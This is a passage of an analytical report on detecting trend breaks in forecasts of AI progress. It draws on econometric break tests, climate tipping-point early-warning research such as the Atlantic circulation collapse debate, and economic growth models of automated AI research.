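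Rossi shows that growth forecasts made three quarters ahead were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, but then badly underestimated how far output would fall in the recession of 2007–09. In January 2008 most of the Federal Reserve's policymakers expected the economy to grow by between 1.3% and 2.0% that year. Revised data show that it shrank by more than 2%. Central banks recognised the danger sooner than private forecasters, judging by the probabilities each group gave to bad outcomes. After the crisis, however, the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more than private forecasters did. The committee of economists that dates US recessions took a year to identify this one, announcing on 1 December 2008 that it had begun in December 2007.

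In 2021 the Federal Reserve's policymakers repeatedly forecast that inflation would return to its old level. The table gives their median projections for the Fed's preferred measure of inflation, from the last quarter of one year to the last quarter of the next.

| Date of projection | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
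| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Outcome | 5.5–6% | 5.5–6% |

During 2021 the policymakers raised their inflation projection for that year by 2.9 percentage points, but their projection for 2022 by only 0.6, as the algebra above predicts for forecasters who keep the old mean. They had a reason to keep it, since their target was 2% and each projection assumed suitable policy. On 30 November 2021 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, told Congress that it was time to stop calling the inflation "transitory". By then, the projection for 2021 had been too low three times in a row.

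But inflation had fallen below 3% by the end of 2023. A forecaster who predicted that each year's inflation would match the previous year's would have been almost exactly right for 2022 and about 3 percentage points too high for 2023.

### Hamilton's regime-switching model

Some changes recur, such as an economy's moves between expansion and recession. A forecaster who treats each recession as a completely new state ignores useful evidence from earlier ones. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model in which a time series switches between a few recurring regimes. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model calculates the probability of each one from the data.

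Hamilton fitted the model to US output from 1951 to 1984. Output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in one regime and shrank by about 0.4% in the other, and the timing of the regimes closely matched the official dates of expansions and recessions. An expansion had a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession had a 75% chance, so expansions lasted about ten quarters on average and recessions about four.

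The calculation has two steps each quarter. If *P* is the latest probability of recession, the probability for the next quarter, before any data for it arrive, is

$$P^-=0.75\,P+0.10\,(1-P)$$

When the new growth figure *y* arrives, the forecaster compares how likely it is in each regime:

$$P_{\text{new}}=\frac{P^-f_R(y)}{P^-f_R(y)+(1-P^-)f_E(y)}$$

Here *f_R*(*y*) and *f_E*(*y*) are the probability densities of that figure in a recession and in an expansion. Hamilton's full model also allows for correlation between quarters. The following example omits this correlation and uses a scatter of 0.8 points around each regime's average.

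Suppose the probability of recession is 5% in one quarter and output shrinks by 0.5% in the next. The probability first rises to 13%, because a recession can begin in any quarter, and then to 59% once the output figure arrives. A second quarter with the same fall raises it to 90%. If output then grows by 1.2%, the probability drops to 23%.

Adams and MacKay's method, described in the previous section, assumes that the data after a change are unrelated to the data before it. Hamilton's model instead uses estimates of what each regime looked like in the past, so it can identify a familiar regime from two or three observations. But it can't describe a regime that has never occurred. If a forecaster fitted slow and fast regimes to past AI progress, and progress then became four times as fast as in the fast regime, the model would give the fast regime a probability near 1 and keep forecasting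 far too little growth.

### The forecast-breakdown test

Forecasters can also test the errors directly, without deciding what changed. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, compare a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. They measure each error by a loss, usually its square. The test statistic is

$$GR=\frac{\sqrt n\,\left(\bar L_{\text{out}}-\bar L_{\text{in}}\right)}{\hat\omega}$$

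where *n* is the number of new forecasts, *L̄*_out is their average loss, *L̄*_in is the average loss on the fitted data, and *ω̂* is the estimated standard deviation of the numerator. If the forecasts are as accurate as the fit led the forecaster to expect, the statistic is close to a standard normal variable in large samples. A value above 1.64 then signals a forecast breakdown with a 5% false alarm rate.

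Suppose an economist fits a model to 48 quarters and the squared residuals average 1. Over the next 12 quarters, the squared forecast errors average 2. If the errors are independent and normal, *ω̂* is about 1.58, so the statistic is √12 × (2 − 1)/1.58, or about 2.2, and the economist declares a breakdown.

The economist must also allow for any forecasting model fitting its own data better than new data. This effect is large for AI trends. If a forecaster fits a straight line to 16 evenly spaced AI models, the squared errors for the next four will be about 55% larger on average than the squared residuals in the fit, even if the trend has not changed. Giacomini and Rossi's test includes a correction that subtracts the expected gap.

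Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation based on the Phillips curve and found a breakdown. They linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy, the kind of cause Lucas had described.

Testing the errors can give a different answer from testing the coefficients. Rossi gives the example of a forecaster who leaves out an input *x* that affects the outcome with strength *β*. The expected squared error is then

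$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\beta^2\sigma_x^2$$

where the two variances describe the noise and the omitted input. If the input becomes more variable, the forecasts get worse although *β* is the same as before, so a test for a change in *β* would find nothing. The reverse can happen too. If *β* rises while the noise falls by the right amount, the coefficient has changed but the forecasts are as accurate as ever. For this reason, Rossi advises people who care about forecasts to test the forecasts.

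The breakdown test has a serious weakness, however, because the forecaster has to choose where the fitted data end and the new data begin. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) point out in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* that the test checks for a change in average loss at exactly that date, so it loses power if the real change came earlier or later. In some of their simulations, larger breaks were harder to detect than small ones, and the chance of detection fell to zero.

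Shifts in the mean are hardest to detect in models that use the previous value of the series and are refitted as new data arrive. A shift pushes the estimate of *ρ*, the coefficient on the previous value, towards 1. The average error after the shift is (1 − *ρ*)(*μ*\* − *μ*), where *μ* and *μ*\* are the means before and after it, so it almost vanishes as *ρ* approaches 1, leaving only a single large error at the moment of the shift. These smaller errors make the refitted model's forecasts better, but they also cause the test to miss the shift.

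Perron and Yamamoto compared tests for forecast breakdown on monthly oil prices from 1986 to 2011, which changed so much that any good test should report a breakdown in a simple forecasting model. The original test detected almost nothing. Their own tests, which search over the possible break dates, reported a breakdown at the 1% level when the model was just a constant. When the model also used the previous month's price, their tests detected the breakdown only if the fitted coefficients were frozen rather than updated. Someone forecasting AI progress should therefore keep an updated version of a trend for making forecasts and a frozen version for detecting breaks.

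A forecaster can sometimes keep a model after a breakdown. Perron and Yamamoto note that forecast losses can also grow because the shocks have become larger, in which case the forecaster may only need to widen the prediction interval.

### Repairing a forecast and what it costs

The quickest repair is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the last forecast was 2 points too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 2 points. Practitioners did this long before econometricians analysed it. Lucas describes how forecasters in the 1970s shifted a model's constant by the average of its recent errors whenever those errors were in the same direction. He credits this habit with making the published forecasts from Wharton, a well-known US model, better than the model's unadjusted output.

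The correction also adds the noise in the latest error to the next forecast, which doubles the variance of the forecast error if the noise is independent. The table shows the average squared error after a lasting shift, in units of the noise variance. The last column is for a forecaster who averages the old and corrected forecasts.

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Old forecast | Corrected forecast | Average of the two |
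|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |

The correction improves the forecast only when the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. The average is never the worst choice in this table, and it is the best for a shift of one standard deviation. That makes it attractive to a forecaster who suspects a break but can't confirm it.

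Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level. For a straight trend line, the forecaster adds the usual growth to the latest observation, which gives the same result as intercept correction. This removes the effect of a jump but not of a change in slope. To handle a change in slope too, the forecaster can assume that the next change will equal the last one. Hendry recommends this second round of differencing for data that are already in differences. But if the scatter around the trend is independent from one observation to the next, the variance of the forecast error rises to six times the variance of the scatter. In the AI example with a scatter of one doubling, the forecaster would remove a bias of 0.214 doublings per release but have a typical error of 2.4 doublings.

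A forecaster can also drop old data and fit the model to a shorter window. If the date of a break is known, it seems obvious to use only the data after it, but Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that this isn't always best. Old data bring bias, but they also reduce the noise in the estimate. For a simple mean with *n*₁ observations before the break and *n*₂ after it, using all of them gives a more accurate estimate whenever

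$$\text{shift}^2<\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages. A forecaster should therefore keep the old data if the true shift is smaller than one standard error, and a test can't reliably detect a shift that small. With four observations on each side, the old data help if the shift is less than 0.71 times the standard deviation of the noise.

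Short windows reduce accuracy even more when estimating trends, because a slope is hard to estimate from a brief record. Suppose again that an AI model appears every two months, with a scatter of one doubling. A forecaster who uses only the last year of data estimates growth with a standard error of 0.12 doublings per month. That is larger than the difference of 0.11 between doubling every 7 months and doubling every 4. With two years of data, the standard error falls to 0.04, but for much of the two years after a change, the window would still include data from before it.

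Forecasters can avoid choosing a single window by giving older data gradually less weight. Rossi reports that, under fairly strict assumptions, weights that shrink by a constant factor with age are best when the parameters drift slowly. Forecasters can also make a forecast with every possible window and average the results. This worked well in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, especially when the break was small and hard to detect.

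### Can forecasters predict a change of regime?

Hamilton's basic model can't predict when an expansion will end. It gives every expansion the same 10% chance of ending each quarter, whether it has lasted one year or eight. Its estimated probability of recession rises sharply only after output has begun to fall.

Other data might give earlier warning. Rossi describes research by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright on which economic indicators could have helped forecasters before the 2007–09 recession. Some would have been useful, but they weren't the ones that work in normal times. A forecaster who chose indicators by their past record would probably have picked the wrong ones.

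In financial markets, a successful forecast can destroy the pattern it relies on. Traders who learn of a profitable rule start to use it, and their trades move prices until the profit disappears. Research that Rossi cites found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. In the mid-1980s, interest rates predicted the pound-dollar exchange rate better than a forecast of no change did, but not afterwards.

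A more direct approach is to model the breaks themselves. Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann use a series' past breaks to estimate the number, size and likely timing of future ones. This can give a realistic prediction interval for a long forecast because it includes the chance of future breaks. But the method needs a series with several past breaks, and the record of AI capabilities is only a few years long.

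Recognising a break in the latest data is also difficult, as the previous section showed, but the causes of a break are sometimes visible before its effects. A central bank may announce a new policy months before forecast errors accumulate, and an AI developer may double its spending on computing power before releasing the models trained with it. Forecasters can't tell from such news how far the trend will move, but they have good reason to test the trend more often and widen the prediction interval before the errors arrive.

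## Climate science: warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they change abruptly. Climate scientists have looked for this pattern as a warning of events such as the collapse of an ocean current. A similar warning for AI would be valuable because the tests in the previous two sections detect a break only after it has happened. But these warnings have proved hard to interpret even in climate science, and AI data lack most of what is needed to detect them. The long argument over whether global warming has paused or accelerated is more useful to AI forecasters, who also need to tell whether a noisy trend has changed slope.

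### Critical slowing down

A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. While the bowl is steep, the ball quickly rolls back after each push. As the bowl slowly becomes shallower, each push moves the ball further and it takes longer to return. At the tipping point, one side flattens completely and the ball rolls out. The system's old resting state no longer exists, so the system moves to a different one.

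The simplest mathematical version has one variable, *x*, which is the distance from the resting state:

$$dx=-k\,x\,dt+\sigma\,dB$$

The first term pulls *x* back towards zero at a rate *k*, and the second adds random disturbances of typical size *σ*. After a time *t*, only a share exp(−*kt*) of any deviation remains. The lag-one autocorrelation *ρ*, which is the correlation between each observation and the one before it, and the variance are

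$$\rho=e^{-k\,\Delta t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2k}$$

where Δ*t* is the time between observations. The table compares a strong and a weak restoring force in a system that someone observes once a year.

| Restoring rate *k* | Time to recover halfway | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.7 years | 0.37 | 0.5*σ*² |
| 0.1 per year | 6.9 years | 0.90 | 5*σ*² |

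As *k* approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. This is called critical slowing down, and it is useful because scientists can measure both symptoms without knowing what is weakening the restoring force.

In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, financial markets and the climate should all show these symptoms, because systems close to such a tipping point behave alike whatever their details. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), a thesis that includes the review, describes the early evidence. Laboratory experiments with lasers and neurons had confirmed the slowing. Dakos and colleagues had also examined records of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the cooling 34 million years ago that covered Antarctica in ice, and found that autocorrelation rose before all of them.

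The result depends on choices such as how to remove the long-term trend and how much data to use for each estimate. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, varied these choices and still found slowing before the abrupt warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 12,800 years ago. Another possible warning is flickering, in which a system briefly jumps into the new state and back before it changes for good. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes extreme events, lasting 20 to 80 years each, that began more than a thousand years before two wet periods in Africa ended.

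### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged from climate models that a collapse this century was very unlikely.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to calculate the date from observations alone. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used a substitute, which climate scientists call a fingerprint. They took monthly sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They then assumed that the circulation follows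 the standard equation for a system that loses its resting state:

$$dx=-\left(A(x-m)^2+\lambda\right)dt+\sigma\,dB$$

Here *A* and *m* are constants, and *λ* is a negative number that rises towards zero as outside conditions change. The resting state is at *m* + √(|*λ*|/*A*), and it disappears when *λ* reaches zero. Close to the resting state, the restoring rate is

$$k=2\sqrt{A|\lambda|}$$

So *k*² is proportional to the remaining distance to the tipping point. If *λ* rises at a constant rate, *k*² falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives the date of the tipping point. By the time the restoring rate *k* has halved, three-quarters of the time to the tipping point has passed.

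Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated the restoring rate in a moving 55-year window and found that its decline most likely began in 1924. Extrapolating the decline to zero gave a tipping date of 2057. They also estimated the date without a window, by choosing the values in the equation that made the observed temperatures most probable, and got 2065. To measure the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 series from the fitted equation and estimated the date again for each, which gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. Their preprint three months earlier had given 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128.

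They also checked how much the answer depended on subtracting exactly twice the global average.

| Multiple of global average subtracted | Estimated collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They had a reason to subtract the average twice, because the result best matched a more direct estimate of the circulation from 1957 to 2004. But the published interval does not include the date they would have obtained by subtracting the average only once, as earlier researchers had done. Like the intervals for AI trends, this interval holds only if the model is right.

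Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's second method on a simulated system that cannot tip. The system's restoring force never weakened, but its average drifted and its disturbances became more correlated over time. The method still gave a collapse date in all 10,000 simulations. On a simple ocean model that can tip, it gave dates that were too early. The equation fitted these simulated data about as well as it had fitted the real Atlantic temperatures, so its good fit to the real record is weak evidence that the date is right.

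The choice of data mattered even more. Early measurements of sea temperature are sparse, so researchers fill the gaps statistically. In the data set that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, this smooths the early decades, so the variance rises partly because coverage improves. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that the variance rose over the whole period in this data set but in none of the alternatives. A second data set moved the estimated collapse to the 3000s, or to after 4700 when combined with a different fingerprint. A third data set comes in 200 versions that reflect measurement uncertainty, and in some cases almost a quarter of them gave no collapse.

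The calculation also assumes that whatever is weakening the circulation will keep changing at its past rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep rising steadily only in an extreme scenario with a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy.

But even when they included the uncertainty in the data, the evidence that the restoring force had weakened was still statistically significant, although the range of collapse dates ran from 2050 to never. A fall in *k* is enough to show that a system has become less stable, but to date the collapse, a scientist also has to know that a tipping point exists, what equation leads to it and how fast the system will approach it.

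Later papers disagree about the circulation's condition. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that the circulation is nearing a tipping point. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that it hasn't weakened. These findings could both be true, because a current can become less stable before it slows noticeably. However, in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation the resting state moves down as *λ* approaches zero, so a circulation that hasn't weakened would be evidence against their model.

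Exactly what would happen is also uncertain. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged that the collapse might be only partial, and *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) discusses that possibility. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are true shifts between two stable states, since some may be temporary responses.

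### Why past collapses look predictable

Researchers chose the eight ancient climate changes because they already knew they were abrupt. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) says sediment data give "an excellent prediction" of the cooling 34 million years ago. But a method that works on known abrupt changes may give the same warning just as often when no tipping point is near.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake to one from a California trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the criminal's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several people might match, so a matching person could easily be innocent.

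To measure the effect on warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Many of the 266 showed a clear rise in variance or autocorrelation before they collapsed, and such rises were far less common among the simulated populations as a whole. A population can reach the threshold by chance only through a rapid run of losses, because otherwise it recovers, and such a run looks like critical slowing down.

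Boettiger and Hastings count these warnings as false alarms even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the warning each population was still more likely to recover. They also fitted an equation for an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 series, and this gave no false alarms. They caution that this method could fail in other cases, and that only repeated experiments avoid the problem entirely.

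AI forecasters can easily repeat the mistake because they have only one history to study. If they collect the best-known jumps in AI capability and look for unusual patterns before each one, they will probably find some. To learn whether a pattern is a useful warning, they also have to count the times it appeared and no jump followed.

### Tipping without warning

A large enough disturbance can push a system out of its resting state while the restoring force is still strong. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model, the average wait for such an accident, with *A* set to 1, is

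$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{|\lambda|}}\exp\left(\frac{8|\lambda|^{3/2}}{3\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponential makes the wait shrink fast. About 60 years before the estimated tipping date, when *λ* is −1.2, the wait is hundreds of thousands of years. Forty years later, when *λ* is −0.4, it is about 50 years. With a 50-year window of data, a significant rise in variance is first detectable when *λ* is about −1.2. The warning is therefore useful for roughly 40 years, after which the circulation could collapse at any time.

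Rapid change can also cause tipping without warning. Suppose that outside conditions move the resting state by *v* units a year while the restoring rate stays at *k*. The system follows, but it trails behind by

$$\frac{v}{k}$$

If the restoring rate *k* is 1 per year, the system trails its resting state by half a unit when that state moves half a unit a year, and by two units when it moves two units a year. If the edge of the stable region is one unit away, the faster change tips the system over. The restoring rate stays the same throughout, so neither the autocorrelation nor the size of the fluctuations gives any warning. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that the strength of warning signals in physical systems depends partly on the speed of the transition.

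The slowing can go undetected in systems with several variables. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes collapses in fairly simple ecological models where the usual indicators gave no warning. Recovery slows along only one combination of variables, and researchers can miss it if disturbances don't push the system in that direction. To know which combination to monitor, they need to understand the mathematical structure of the collapse, which they often learn only afterwards.

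False alarms can be just as systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs even though they have no tipping point.

### Did global warming pause or speed up?

After the very hot year of 1998, global temperatures seemed to level off for more than a decade, and many studies offered explanations for the pause, such as changes in the Pacific Ocean. But *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers found no change in the warming rate around 1998 when they tested for a changepoint, the climate scientists' term for the date of a structural break. The trends before and after 1998 were statistically indistinguishable even when researchers assumed the date in advance.

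The record heat of 2023 prompted the opposite claim, that warming had accelerated. Beaulieu and colleagues searched four temperature records, most of them beginning in 1850, for changes in slope at unknown dates, allowing for correlation between successive years. When they required the trend lines to meet at each break, they found only one break in each record, between 1967 and 1973. When they wrongly treated the years as independent, they also found breaks around 2000 and 2012.

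They then calculated the smallest acceleration the test could detect. In one record, the strongest candidate was a break in 2012, after which warming appeared to be 53% faster. Because there were only 11 years of data after the break, the increase would have had to be more than 100% to be significant. The table shows the smallest detectable increase for two other starting dates.

| Start of acceleration | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
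|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

Sixteen more years of data would help much less in detecting a break in 1990, because the earlier trend began around 1970 and would still be estimated from only 20 years of data. More data on AI capabilities would likewise help less if the period before the break was short.

Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* points out that climate scientists expected the warming rate to increase by much less than the roughly 85% the test needed to detect a break in 2010. The test could easily have missed the expected acceleration, so finding no significant break was only weak evidence that it hadn't happened.

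Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, made the test more sensitive by reducing the noise. They estimated how much El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had affected global temperature, and subtracted these effects. They then ran the same changepoint test as Beaulieu and colleagues. The acceleration was still not significant in the original data, even with 2024 included, but all five adjusted temperature records showed a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence.

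For a straight line through evenly spaced data with independent errors, halving the scatter improves the estimate of the slope as much as observing for 59% longer. AI forecasters could also reduce scatter by adjusting capability scores for known differences between tests, such as how much computing power each model may use and whether cheating counts as success. They should choose these adjustments before they look for a break in the trend, because otherwise they could pick ones that create a break.

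The adjustment for natural causes is also the part most criticized. Skeptical Science calls it more an art than a science, and Foster and Rahmstorf accept that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain. Without those two years, only two of the five records still show a significant break. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, says there is "some evidence for acceleration". Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, remained less sure that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

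The size of the acceleration is even less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf's model with a single break puts recent warming at 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, compared with a long-term rate of about 0.2°C. Their smooth curve puts it at only 0.25 to 0.29°C. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* cites two other estimates of 0.27°C. Foster and Rahmstorf could reject a constant rate with either model, but a forecaster can't tell from a significant test which replacement to use.

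### Would these warnings work for AI?

Critical slowing down requires a resting state that the system returns to, and AI progress doesn't seem to have one. When a developer discovers a better training method, later AI models keep the benefit, so the gain doesn't fade the way a disturbance to an ocean current does. If most deviations from the trend are permanent, *k* is close to zero from the start, and the autocorrelation is always near 1, as it would be just before a tipping point.

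The system must also approach its tipping point slowly compared with the time it takes to recover. The forces behind AI progress can change quickly, for example when developers sharply increase their spending. Progress can also speed up without a tipping point. If AI gradually takes over more AI research, the trend can become steeper without any stable state disappearing.

Even if AI progress met these conditions, forecasters would need far more data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derived the length of the window needed to detect, from the variance, that the restoring rate has fallen from *k*₀ to *k*:

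$$T>2q^2\left(\frac{k/\sqrt{k_0}+k_0/\sqrt{k}}{k_0-k}\right)^2$$

For 95% confidence, *q* is about 1.64, and if the restoring rate halves, *T* is about 79/*k*₀. Suppose deviations from an AI trend shrink to 37% of their size in four months, so *k*₀ is 3 per year. Detecting a halving would then take about 26 years of data. The Atlantic temperatures have almost the same restoring rate, but scientists have 150 years of monthly values for them.

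Finally, the disturbances and the quality of measurement must stay constant. The latest time horizon estimates are noisier than earlier ones, so their variance would rise even if nothing about AI progress had changed. A saturated benchmark lowers variance, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

Changepoint tests need only a trend and a realistic description of the noise, not a resting state or an approaching tipping point. AI forecasters can also calculate the smallest change they could detect, as Beaulieu and colleagues did. In the earlier example, the time horizon doubles every 7 months, a new AI model appears every two months and the scatter is one doubling. Even if the forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly, the measured growth rate must differ from the old one by at least the following amount to be significant at the 5% level.

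| Time since the change | Smallest significant change in growth rate |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 183% |
| 12 months | 72% |
| 24 months | 27% |

The calculation allows for a change in either direction. Beaulieu and colleagues warn that testing only for an increase, after the same data have suggested one, overstates its statistical significance. If the doubling time changed to 4 months, the growth rate would rise by 75%, and the forecaster could only just detect the change after a year.

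## Economic growth models of AI and the data that would refute them

A trend line can show that AI progress has sped up, but not why, or whether the speed-up will last. Economists use growth models to try to answer both questions. Some models predict that AI will make growth slightly faster and others predict explosive growth, depending on a few parameters that economists can estimate only roughly.

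### Automation with steady growth

The simplest model treats AI as one more kind of capital, like machines and buildings. Output *Y* depends on productivity *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

$$Y=A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and it rises as machines take over more tasks. Suppose that the number of workers is constant and people invest a fixed share of output. In the long run, capital then grows as fast as output. If *g* is the growth rate of output and *g_A* that of productivity, *g* = *g_A* + *αg*, so

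$$g=\frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

If productivity grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.7% a year when *α* is 0.4 and by 5% when *α* is 0.8. Automation raises growth, but growth settles at a new steady rate as long as *α* stays below 1. The forecast therefore depends on how far *α* will rise. If *α* rose a lot and output growth didn't, the model would be wrong, unless productivity growth had slowed at the same time.

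When *α* reaches 1, labour no longer limits output, and the formula becomes *Y* = *AK*. If people invest a share *s* of output, capital grows at the rate *sA*, so each improvement in *A* makes the economy grow faster. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad range of other models also predict explosive growth if AI allows capital to replace labour.

### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

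How well capital can replace labour is itself a parameter, the elasticity of substitution *σ*. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, companies raise their ratio of capital to labour by *σ*%. The formula above assumes that *σ* is exactly 1. The general version is

$$Y=\left[a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *a* is the weight of capital in production. The table shows output when *a* is 0.5, labour stays at 1 and only capital grows.

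| Capital | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 1 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never doubles, because the tasks that only people can do limit it, but with an elasticity of 2, output eventually grows almost in proportion to capital.

As capital grows to 100, its share of income falls to 1% in the first case and rises to 91% in the last. A capital share that keeps rising as computing power becomes abundant is therefore evidence against permanent bottlenecks. It isn't conclusive, because the share also rises if companies automate more tasks, which increases *a*.

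Research can have bottlenecks too. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine existing ideas, but researchers end up combining ideas that are closer together. In a numerical simulation, automation beyond a certain level slowed the growth of knowledge.

### When AI improves AI

The most dramatic forecasts come from models in which AI does the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask whether this could compress years of progress into months through better software alone. They start from an equation that economists often use for innovation:

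$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

*A* is now the quality of AI software and *R* is the effective amount of research. *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when research increases, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. If a developer halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. So *R* grows in proportion to *A*, or *R* = *kA*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

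$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if *λ* is smaller, it falls. Economists often write the feedback condition, *λ* > *β*, as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*.

Suppose that *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 15 times the length of the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, *A* becomes infinite after 5.6 years.

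Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling raises the growth rate by 31%. Solving the equation gives the growth rate at any time, relative to its value when full automation begins. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the table again assumes, growth is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

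| Months since full automation | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| 12 | 1.2× | 2.7× |
| 18 | 1.4× | 19× |

The values of *r* in the two columns are similar, at 1.2 and 1.4, but *r* determines only whether growth accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. In the slower case, the growth rate rises by about a fifth in the first year, far too little for the tests in the earlier sections to detect with one noisy measurement every two months.

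No real process reaches infinity, so a model of this kind must stop applying at some point. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year. With their central values, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving one AI model after its main training.

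### What would settle the value of *r*

The central estimates of *r* for the three research areas range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with progress that fades.

These estimates also come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly, which raises the same problem as the Lucas critique. Some of the progress that economists attribute to researchers may have come from more computing power. Suppose that *λ* = 1.40 describes researchers and computing power growing together, and that researchers account for 70% of the effect. If computing power then stopped growing, the effective *λ* would be 0.98, which is just below *β*, so progress would slow.

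The estimates could also be too low. Most of them omit improvements made after an AI model's main training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that millions of mediocre ones couldn't.

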